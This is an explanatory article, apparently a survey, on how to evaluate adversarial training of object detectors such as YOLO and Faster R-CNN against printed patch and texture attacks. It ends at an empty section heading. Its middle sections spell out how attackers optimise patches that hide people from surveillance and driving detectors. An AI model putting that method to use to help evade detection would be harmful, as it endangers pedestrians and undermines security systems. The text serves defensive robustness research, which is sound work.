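# How to judge adversarial training for object detectors against physical attacks

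## How do object detectors, printed attacks and adversarial training work?

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Driverless cars, robots and surveillance systems use such models. A person can sometimes avoid detection by wearing a printed pattern or holding it up to the camera. Such an attack is called physically realisable because the attacker alters things in front of the camera rather than the digital image. The best-regarded defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the detector on inputs altered to raise its error, so that it learns to resist them. To judge whether the training has worked, readers need to know how detectors produce and score their boxes, how attackers compute their patterns, and how developers find attacks to train on.

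### From image to boxes

One example of an object detector is YOLOv2, which *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacks. The network reduces an image to a grid with one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels, and makes five predictions per cell. Each prediction contains two numbers for the centre of a box, two for its width and height, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains an object of any sort), and one score for each class. An image 416 pixels on a side gives 13 by 13 cells and therefore 845 candidate boxes, even if it shows only three people.

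A confidence threshold removes most candidate boxes. Those left tend to cluster around the real objects, with several boxes for each, and most detectors remove the extras with non-maximum suppression. Henderson and Ferrari (2016) describe the steps in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*. For each class, the procedure keeps the highest-scoring box and discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, such as 30%. It then does the same with the highest-scoring box among those left, and repeats this until every box has been kept or discarded.

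"Overlap" here means intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of } A\cap B}{\text{area of } A\cup B}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A small shift lowers the score more than one might expect. If two identical boxes, each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, are offset sideways by 25 pixels, they share 15,000 pixels out of a combined 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. An offset of a third of the width lowers it to 0.5.

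Detectors differ in how they produce the candidates. Two-stage detectors, such as the standard example Faster R-CNN, first generate region proposals (boxes that may contain something, with no class attached) and then classify and refine each one. One-stage detectors such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes over the whole image in one pass, which is faster. Transformer detectors began with DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020). DETR always returns a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical image. During training, a matching algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the model is trained to label all the others "no object". Because a second box on the same object increases the training loss, the model learns not to produce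 one, so DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

That last difference is fading. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-stage convolutional detector that also runs without suppression, using a one-to-one output branch. The paper notes that most convolutional detectors still rely on suppression.

How hard a detector is to attack depends on its architecture. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs. They found it much harder to fool than an image classifier, because many proposals of different sizes and shapes can cover a single object, and the attack has to mislead the model in all of them. Pruning steps like non-maximum suppression are also usually not differentiable, so an attacker cannot compute through them how a change in the pixels would change the output. Chen and colleagues got round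 this by running the first stage, treating the surviving proposals as fixed and attacking their classification, and repeating this at every step. Success against one design is also weak evidence of success against another. For example, the patches that Thys and colleagues optimised on YOLOv2 did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### From boxes to AP50

Most robustness figures in this field are AP50 values, meaning average precision when a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. For example, suppose a test set contains four people, A to D, and the detector returns six "person" boxes after suppression. The calculation pools the boxes from all images and goes through them from highest to lowest confidence. A box is a true positive if its IoU with a person's true box is at least 0.5 and no higher-scoring box has already been matched to that person. Otherwise, it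 is a false positive. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are true positives, and recall is the share of the four people found so far.

| Rank | Confidence | Best match (IoU) | Verdict | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | A (0.71) | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | B (0.74) | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | A (0.55) | false positive, A already found | 0.67 | 0.50 |
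| 4 | 0.65 | C (0.58) | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | D (0.38) | false positive, overlap too small | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.30 | D (0.70) | true positive | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Precision dips and recovers on the way down. The usual convention, which Henderson and Ferrari also describe, smooths out the dips by replacing each precision with the highest value found at the same or any higher recall. That leaves 1.00 for the first half of the recall range, 0.75 for the third quarter and 0.67 for the last. AP50 is the area under this curve:

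$$0.25(1.00)+0.25(1.00)+0.25(0.75)+0.25(0.67)\approx 0.854$$

If C and D wear patches that work perfectly, boxes 4, 5 and 6 vanish. Recall then stops at 0.5, the curve is zero beyond that point, and AP50 falls to 0.50. Confidence scores affect AP50 only through their order, so an attack that halved every score in the table would not change AP50.

Some benchmarks sample the curve at evenly spaced recall values instead of taking the exact area. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses 11 points and COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs, uses 101, according to *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020). In the example above, the results would be 0.864 and 0.856, so the choice of convention cannot explain a large gap between two papers, but the IoU threshold can. COCO's main metric averages AP over ten thresholds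 from 0.50 to 0.95, according to the table of metrics in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, and is lower than AP50 for the same detector. With several classes, the mean of the per-class values is called mean average precision, or mAP.

### How an attacker computes a patch

An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to a small region, with large pixel changes allowed inside it. Making one looks a lot like training a network in reverse. In ordinary training the images stay fixed and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. Here the attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the pixels of the patch. This requires full knowledge of the model, including its weights, which makes it a white-box attack. For a hiding attack, whose aim is to make the detector miss a real object, the problem in general form is

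$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[S\big((1-M_t)\odot x+M_t\odot t(P)\big)\Big]+\alpha L_{\text{print}}+\beta L_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $P$ is the patch, $x$ a training photograph and $t$ a random change to the patch's appearance. The mask $M_t$ equals 1 where the changed patch lands and 0 elsewhere, so the expression inside $S$ is simply the photograph with the patch pasted on. $S$ is the detector's confidence in whatever the attacker wants to hide. An appearing attack, which makes the detector report an object that is not there, raises a confidence instead.

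Thys and colleagues did this for people, who vary far more in appearance than the stop signs of earlier work. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians to locate the people, then pasted the current patch at a fixed position relative to each box. On each pass they randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise, and shifted its brightness and contrast. They then ran the detector on the patched images and took $S$ to be the highest objectness score anywhere in the image. They traced the gradient of $S$ back through the whole network and the random changes to find how to alter each pixel of the patch to lower that score.

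The other two terms account for the printer and the camera. $L_{\text{print}}$ sums the distance from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. $L_{\text{smooth}}$, usually called total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises fine noise.

Thys and colleagues measured the share of people the detector still found at a confidence threshold of 0.4. Without a patch, the share is 100% by construction, because they used the detector's own output on the clean images as the ground truth. A control patch of random noise reduced it to 87% just by covering part of the body. A patch optimised to lower the objectness score reduced it to 26%. Lowering the "person" score instead reduced it only to 78%, and lowering the product of the two scores reduced it to 39%. Attacks on the class score tend to make the detector assign the person to another class,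 and one patch made with the product came to look like a teddy bear, which is a COCO class. These figures all come from digital tests. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch on a board about 40 cm square and filmed it. It seemed to work well as long as the wearer held it in the right position, but they gave no figures for that test.

The random changes $t$ come from a technique called expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers. Patterns optimised for a single fixed image often stop working after a slight turn or a change of light. Athalye and colleagues therefore chose a distribution $T$ of such changes and maximised the average success over it:

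$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\epsilon$$

Here $y_t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how different the altered object $x'$ looks from the original $x$ after both undergo the same change. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the method draws new random changes at each optimisation step and follows the average gradient. The changes can include rendering a textured 3D object from a new viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle this way, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso, as intended, 59 times. Chen and colleagues applied the technique to detectors, adding a mask so that only the red of the stop sign changed and the white lettering did not.

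Expectation over transformation produces a pattern that works over the distribution of conditions its maker chose. Athalye and colleagues call their distribution a proxy for the physical one, since nobody can model every effect of printers, lamps and lenses. A pattern generally needs larger changes to succeed across a wider distribution. So when a patch fails against a defended detector, the defence may have stopped it, or the attacker may have optimised over too few conditions, or over far more than the test contains.

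### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, the loss $L$ being a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by putting an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

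For every image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximum asks for the worst alteration $\delta$ within a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. The outer minimum asks for weights that do well even then. The set $\mathcal{S}$ carries the whole definition of the attacker. Mądry and colleagues used L-infinity attacks, which may change every pixel of the image, each by at most a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$. No one can print such a change onto a scene. For patches on detectors, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write the same formula with a mask:

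$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta}L_d(f_\theta(x+\delta\odot M),y)\Big]$$

$L_d$ is the detector's loss and $f_\theta$ is the detector. The mask $M$ limits the change to patch areas, and every box may contain a patch. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\beta$ can be as large as 1, so the patch can take any colour. By comparison, a typical L-infinity budget for detectors is 4/255.

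The inner maximum has no exact solution for a neural network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss. PGD moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then clips the result back into the permitted set. For a patch, the same update applies only inside the mask. An ordinary training step then updates the model on the attacked image, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, using seven PGD steps from a random starting point, with a step size of 2 and a total budget of 8, both on the 0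 to 255 pixel scale.

Seven steps require seven extra passes through the network for each batch, so using fewer saves computation. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, of size $\varepsilon$. Any alteration that an attack finds gives a loss no higher than the true maximum, so training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the attack is weak, that bound can become small while the true worst case stays as bad as before. Mądry and colleagues saw this with large budgets, where networks trained on single-step attacks overfitted to the narrow range of examples the method produces and had no robustness to PGD. The problem is less severe with small budgets because the single step lands close to where PGD would.

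Even their well-trained networks scored lower under stronger attacks. The same CIFAR10 classifier scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD (the attack it had trained on) and 45.8% under twenty steps. An evaluator who used only the single-step attack would have overstated the robust accuracy by ten points. They also cite earlier work by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who trained and tested with single-step attacks only and reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7 on a 0 to 1 scale. That figure cannot reflect real robustness, because changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

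Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients. This is decent evidence that PGD is reliable for small L-infinity budgets on small images that each show one object. It does not necessarily apply to attacks on detectors that use a patch with unrestricted colours, where the attacker also chooses the location. Li and colleagues also warn that if the training patch always sits at the same spot relative to the bounding box, the detector may simply use the patch to locate the box.

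Training against a stronger inner attack does not always make a model more robust either. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image. Li and colleagues saw robustness drop when they doubled the size of the training patch. They guess that the model has limited capacity and that such a large patch destroys too much of the object.

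### Why detection is harder to evaluate than classification

A classifier assigns one label to an image, so an attack on it either changes that label or fails. A detector can miss a person, label them as something else, put the box in the wrong place, or report a person where there is none. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) say that work on robust detectors lags behind work on robust classifiers because of this variety of errors and the lack of a shared test.

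A detector's loss typically adds up terms for the object's class, the box's position and objectness. The attack used in adversarial training may raise this sum mostly through one term, for instance by causing false detections. The detector then gets little training against patches that hide people.

An evaluator can count images, objects, or only the objects that carry a patch, and get quite different figures from the same run. COCO images contain seven objects on average, and one training image has 63. If a patch hides a person in an image with seven objects, the attack has succeeded completely on that person, but the detector's output for the other six objects is intact. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists four measures for attacks on detectors: the drop in mAP, the fall in correct detections, the rise in false ones, and the share of objects that disappear.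 A hiding attack can make many objects disappear without adding false detections.

Whether an object counts as undetected depends on the confidence threshold. Chen and colleagues counted a stop sign as undetected only when its score fell below 30%, rather than the software's default of 50%, which made it harder for their attack to succeed. Faster R-CNN also sometimes detected the same sign as both a stop sign and a person, in two overlapping boxes, a problem that doesn't arise with a plain classifier. The researchers counted the attack as successful only when the false class had the highest score.

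## What should the attacker be allowed to do?

A robustness figure depends on the limits the evaluator sets for the attacker. An attacker with no limits always wins, for instance by altering the detector's weights or covering the person with a sheet. A threat model states the limits: what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can test a claim of robustness that doesn't specify the attacker.

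For printed attacks on detectors, an evaluator has to settle:

- the goal, such as hiding a person or making a false one appear
- where the pattern goes (on the object, beside it, over all of it, or as a translucent layer)
- how much of the object it covers
- how far each pixel may change
- how many patterns the attacker may use
- whether one pattern must work in every image, or the attacker may compute a new one each time
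- what the attacker knows about the detector and its defence

### Goal

Most work on physical attacks studies hiding objects from the detector, since a car that misses a pedestrian usually does more harm than one that brakes for nothing. A defence against hiding may not help against attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *AdROD*, where their defence generates a fresh set of detectors from random noise for every video frame. They also point out that lowering the confidence threshold recovers some hidden objects but adds false detections. A test that uses only hiding attacks and counts only missed objects therefore favours a detector that reports too many objects.

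The evaluator also has to define "hidden". Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if no box overlaps the object, if the class is wrong, or if the box is badly placed. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is far more lenient towards the defence. By default, it counts an object as found if a box of the right class touches any part of it, so a box around a person's foot is enough. The method runs an ordinary detector on many half-masked copies of the image, some of which exclude the patch, and this makes it possible to prove that certain objects stay detectable. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, with a patch far from the object, the proof held for 59% or 68% of objects, depending on the detector. With a required IoU of at least 0.5, the share was about 50%.

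### Where the pattern goes

The patch's location matters even more. With the same defence, the same patch size and the better of the two detectors, Xiang and colleagues' guarantee covered 68.0% of objects when the patch was far away (more than 10% of the image's height and width from the object), 55.2% when it was close, and 22.5% when it could overlap the object.

A patch can also hide objects it doesn't touch. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images, covering just under 6% of each. They tested only images where no object of the target class overlapped the patch. One patch per class, reused on every test image, lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.9% to 56.2%. AP fell from 79.3% to 29.7% for aeroplanes but only from 75.4% to 65.2% for people,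 and it hardly changed for dining tables. White patches and random noise in the same corner had no effect.

Saha and colleagues attribute the effect to context. In a deep network, each output depends on pixels from the whole image, so the detector learns to use the surroundings as evidence. They checked this by shrinking the filters in the later layers, which narrows the area each output depends on. The modified detector scored 59.6% both with and without the patch. This strongly supports the explanation, though the change lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. A gentler version, which penalised influence from outside the box during training, kept clean mAP at 76.1% and raised the attacked figure to 64.8%. Adversarial training scored 70.5% on clean images and 50.5% under attack, which is worse than no defence. But Saha and colleagues included it only as a baseline and made its training patches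 with 30 optimisation steps. A second model, trained on patches made with 2,000 steps, did even worse.

Saha and colleagues also removed false detections at the patch itself before computing mAP. Otherwise a patch could lower the score by producing many false boxes without hiding any objects.

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) used a patch that could be anywhere in the image to suppress virtually every detection by YOLOv3, not just those of one class. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) measures the success of such attacks against the same image with a plain white patch, so that objects the patch merely covers do not count. The evidence from printed patches is less consistent. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a drone test with patches on a Jeep and on the ground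 along its route, which did not work as intended in any frame. Still, a developer who trains and tests only with patches inside the bounding boxes does not find out whether the detector can resist a patch in the corner of the image.

At the other extreme, an adversarial texture, such as one printed across a whole outfit, covers most of the object. Li and colleagues tested SAC, a defence that finds patches and blanks them out, against both kinds of attack. With SAC, the detector's AP50 for people was 57.1% under a patch and 0.3% under a texture. Without it, AP50 was 37.3% and 0.2%. The two tests used different images, but clean accuracy was above 85% on both sets, so the images can't explain the drop to 0.3%.

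An attacker might also cover a whole object with a translucent pattern, as Wu and colleagues did in tests on a stop sign. A detector trained on solid stop-sign patches resisted solid patches well, but it did worse than AdROD against translucent patterns at opacities up to 0.3. The attacker could instead alter the camera. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists a translucent sticker for the camera lens that cut AP on stop signs from 95.2% to 52.7%. This attack requires access to the camera, which is plausible for a doorbell but less so for a stranger's car.

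### Size, number and reuse

Researchers report patch size as a share of either the object or the image, and the two are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues' general test used patches covering 1% to 5% of each object's box. Xiang and colleagues' default is 1% of the image. In a 416 by 416 image, that is about 1,730 pixels, which is roughly 9% of a 100 by 200 box around a person and more than the entire area of a 25 by 60 box around a distant person.

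Larger patches are harder to defend against, even for defences that look for patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on a shared dataset, APDE, and found that the defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected detection of the person less well against them.

Splitting a patch can help the attacker too. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for aerial and satellite images, puts several patches on each target. When Xiang and colleagues replaced one 1% patch with two 0.5% patches, the share of objects they could certify fell from 58.9% to 51.7% for patches far from the object, from 46.7% to 24.6% for patches close to it and from 18.0% to 5.1% for patches over it. Some of this fall may come from the coarser set of masks they used to limit computation. But they checked only one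 in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, on 200 images, so the two-patch figures could be too high. Zheng and colleagues saw much smaller losses when they tested a single existing attack. With NutNet, one of the strongest defences in their comparison, AP50 on a YOLOv3 detector fell from 87.4% with one patch to 82.1% with three.

Someone who prints a shirt has to choose the pattern before knowing what the camera will see, so they need a universal pattern, one that works in many images. An attack that computes a new pattern for each image is a useful worst case, but it can make a defence look weaker than it would be against a printed pattern. Winter and colleagues note that universal patterns are generally less effective than per-image ones. Saha and colleagues found almost no difference, with a drop of 20.6 points for both. But they gave the per-image attack at most 250 steps, and a longer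 run might have produced a difference.

### A faint change everywhere or a strong change in one place

We can compare the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 with a patch that covers a tenth of a person's 100 by 200 pixel bounding box in a 416 by 416 colour image.

| | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | Unrestricted patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels the attacker may change | 173,056 (all) | 2,000 (1.2%) |
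| Colour values, at three per pixel | 519,168 | 6,000 |
| Largest change to one value | 4 levels | 255 levels |
| Largest sum of all changes | 2.08 million levels | 1.53 million levels |
| Largest Euclidean distance from the original | 2,882 | 19,752 |

The L-infinity attacker can make slightly more change in total, but can change each value only a little. The patch attacker can change only about 1% of the values, but can set those freely. Each attacker can produce images that the other can't, so resistance to one attack does not logically imply resistance to the other.

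Nobody can print the L-infinity pattern, because it covers the sky, the road and everyone else in view and has to line up with the camera's pixels. Four levels is also only 1.6% of the brightness range, so a small printing error or a change in the light could swamp it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue more broadly that rules limiting the attacker to small changes match no specific security concern, because real attackers rarely need their changes to go unnoticed. They describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally and crop or re-film the picture to get past automated filters. The viewers can see the changes and don't mind. Likewise, someone in a patterned shirt only has to avoid looking suspicious, and only when a human is watching.

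Carlini and colleagues accept that the L-infinity threat model is highly limited, but they defend testing it because it is precise enough for researchers to compare results and build on them. They also think that a model that fails against small L-infinity changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic threat models. ObjectSeeker looks like an exception to this second argument. It can guarantee some detections against a patch because masking removes the patch, but a change spread over every pixel would remain in every masked copy.

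L-infinity training sometimes helps against patches. On Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues found that it raised AP50 under a patch attack from 37.3% to 56.1%, though its developers had not designed it for patches. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, the same kind of training lowered AP50 from 53.9% to 29.9%. An L-infinity score is therefore a poor substitute for a patch test. Winter and colleagues' benchmark covers only digital attacks without patches, so it provides limited evidence about printed attacks.

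The limits on the attacker can also differ between training and testing. When training Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues let their patches change each pixel value by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, but they then tested it against patterns without that limit.

### What the attacker knows

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how a system works and lacks only the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to defences. They let a defender keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that any convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the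 architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

AdROD meets the standard for secrets because, in the stronger of Wu and colleagues' two settings, the attacker knows the whole defence and the distribution of the noise, but not the values drawn for a given frame. Patches made on the undefended detector succeeded against AdROD in 19.5% of cases, and the best patch made with this knowledge succeeded in 25.7%.

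The term "white-box" can mislead here, because the attacker may know the detector but not the defence. Zheng and colleagues made the patches in APDE with full knowledge of each detector and describe this as a worst case, but they made them on undefended detectors. When they ran separate attacks with knowledge of the defences, several defences that had looked good did much worse. The order of moves also matters, because it affects what each side knows about the other. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect the attacker's patterns and train on them. In the street, the developer usually ships a detector first and the attacker then studies it.

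### How published threat models compare

| Work | Goal | Patterns | Attacker's knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues (PBCAT) | Mainly hiding people | In training, up to one patch in every box; in tests, patches and whole outfits | Everything |
| Zheng and colleagues (APDE) | Hiding people or making objects appear | Universal patches on people, with one to three in some tests | The detector; also the defence in separate tests |
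| Xiang and colleagues (ObjectSeeker) | Hiding any object | One patch of a stated size, at any location in a stated set | Everything |
| Wu and colleagues (AdROD) | Hiding, mislabelling or misplacing a real object | Visible patterns on the object, projected onto it or near it | Everything except the runtime noise, in the stronger setting |

These differences can lead to very different results for the same defence. Zheng and colleagues report an AP50 of about 69% for ObjectSeeker on YOLOv3 with one patch on the person. Xiang and colleagues' own figure for a patch over the object is 18% to 22.5%. The metrics and detectors differ. Also, Zheng and colleagues ran one existing attack, while Xiang and colleagues counted only objects that no patch of the stated size could hide.

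### Does a defence have to answer for attacks it never named?

Carlini and colleagues hold that critics should attack a defence only within its stated threat model. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses a larger or different change may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defence. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) repeats the rule and calls those who follow it "fair attackers".

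The best argument for this rule is that no defence could pass without it, because a critic can always enlarge the patch until it covers the person and a human would miss them too. A fixed threat model makes a claim specific enough to be shown false, so people can check it and improve on it. Proofs also need one, since, as Xiang and colleagues note, nobody can certify a defence against an attacker of unknown ability.

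Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, take the opposite view. Real attackers have no reason to respect a paper's threat model, and they adapt. Kang and colleagues cite online advertisers, who alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation. They therefore tested image classifiers on six kinds of attack that developers were not supposed to train on, including warping, simulated fog and simulated snow. They scored each model on each attack $A$ as

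$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy at attack strength $\varepsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy that they reached at that strength by training against $A$ itself. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as one trained for that very attack. The six strengths matter because a model can look robust to a new attack when the attack is weak and then fail when it is stronger.

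A model trained with an L-infinity budget of 4 levels scored 72.1 against L-infinity attacks and averaged 42.3 against the six unseen attacks. Raising the budget to 32 levels improved the L-infinity score to 88.1 but lowered the unseen average to 31.8. Testing only L-infinity attacks would therefore have made the 32-level model look better. Both models still did better on unseen attacks than a model with no adversarial training, which scored 14.0.

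The same thing happens with detectors. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained one on stop signs with patches. This cut the success rates of three standard patch attacks on stop signs from 70–85% to 15–19%. Two patch attacks on people still succeeded 68% and 65% of the time, compared with 69% and 59% on the undefended model. Carlini and colleagues would presumably reply that the defence was only meant to protect stop signs. That is fair, but a carmaker would still want to know whether attacks on people work.

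Someone has to choose the unseen attacks used for testing, and once those attacks are published, developers can train on them. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) offers a partial way around this problem. It proves a bound on how much robustness a model can lose when the real threat model is broader than the one it trained on. The bound depends on how far an attack can move the model's internal features. In the paper's experiments, training that limits this movement improved robustness to unseen attacks.

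The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Carlini and colleagues also call tests outside the threat model important and useful, and object only to calling the result a break. The remaining question is whether people who publish a defence should run such tests themselves. For printed attacks they probably should, at least where a limit in the threat model exists for convenience. "One square patch covering 1% of the image" makes a proof tractable, but an attacker can print two patches or a larger one. However, "the attacker cannot touch the camera" can be a fact about where the detector will run, and a developer who relies on it can reasonably leave lens stickers out of the tests.

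## How are detectors adversarially trained, and against what?

Researchers first trained detectors to resist L-infinity attacks, which can't be printed, because they were adapting a method that used those attacks and already worked for classifiers. Others trained classifiers on patches, and Li and colleagues later combined both kinds of training for detectors in PBCAT.

### L-infinity training

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made an early attempt to adversarially train the one-stage detector SSD. They found that the gradients of the class and position terms in the detector's loss often disagree, so the terms can interfere with each other when an attack follows their sum. Their method therefore makes two attacks on each training image, one to raise the class loss and one to raise the position loss, and trains on whichever attacked image gives the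 higher total loss. Each attack takes a single gradient step and can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255.

On PASCAL VOC photographs, an ordinary SSD had an AP50 of 72.1% on clean images and 1.5% under an attack on the class loss. Zhang and Wang's training raised AP50 under attack to 29.1% but lowered it on clean images to 48.0%. Training on attacks against the summed loss did worse on both, with 38.7% on clean images and 18.3% under attack. Zhang and Wang's method also worked on YOLOv3, where it raised AP50 under DAG, an existing attack, from 0.1% to 27.6%.

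*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) addresses a different imbalance. If a photograph shows ten people and one dog, an attack on the total loss concentrates on the people, so the detector gets little training on attacked dogs. The method weights each object's loss according to how many objects of its class are in the image, so that the attack affects every class about equally.

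Both methods greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, traced this to a conflict in training, where learning from attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and vice versa. Their detector, RobustDet, contains a small extra network that classifies the image as clean or attacked. The detector then blends several sets of filters according to the result, so clean and attacked images can be processed with different filters. They reported an AP50 of 75.4% on clean images, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5% under the attack on the class loss, compared with 29.1% for Zhang and Wang's method and 22.4% for class-aware training.

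RobustDet's AP50 fell from 41.5% to 0.7% under a better attack, below the 1.3% of an SSD with no defence. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, ran its released code and weights with the same budget and changed only the step size. Earlier evaluations had used PGD steps as large as the whole budget, while theirs used steps a quarter of that size. They found that the extra network worked only when the changes were large, so several small steps could get past it.

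In the same test, Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6%, class-aware training 21.0%, and plain training on the summed loss 20.7%. So the two refinements made almost no difference, although Zhang and Wang had measured an advantage of more than ten points over the summed loss. But Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, while Li, Chen and Hu started from detectors pretrained on clean images. It is still unclear which errors the training attack should aim to cause. Winter and colleagues report that, for attacks without patches, training on a mix of attacks with different goals works better than training on any single attack.

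### Robust backbones

Most detectors consist of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a detection head, which turns the features into boxes and classes. Developers usually train the backbone to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images labelled with boxes. Earlier researchers had added attacks only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu started with a ResNet-50 backbone that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet and released, and then added attacks in the second stage too. The PBCAT paper, which Li and Hu also worked on, calls this recipe AdvOD.

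On PASCAL VOC, the robust backbone raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 19.0% to 32.2% under the class-loss attack and from 58.5% to 69.7% on clean images. Most of the robustness seems to come from the first stage, because AP50 under attack was still 30.0% with the backbone frozen in the second stage. It dropped to 21.2% when the backbone had the same learning rate as the rest of the detector, presumably because the new training overwrote much of what the backbone had learned. AdvOD therefore trains the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

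The choice of head seemed to matter much less. Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer detector DN-DETR on COCO with the same backbone and a budget of 4 levels. These detectors find boxes in very different ways, yet they scored 25.5%, 25.2% and 27.7% under the class-loss attack. A more robust backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised all three to about 32%. Attacks also transferred more easily between detectors that shared a backbone.

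AdvOD still lowers accuracy on clean images. Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 on COCO was 62.2% after ordinary training and 49.3% after AdvOD. Li, Chen and Hu tested AdvOD only against L-infinity attacks. Li and colleagues later tested the released detectors against wearable patches and textures. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a similar test.

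### Patch training began with classifiers

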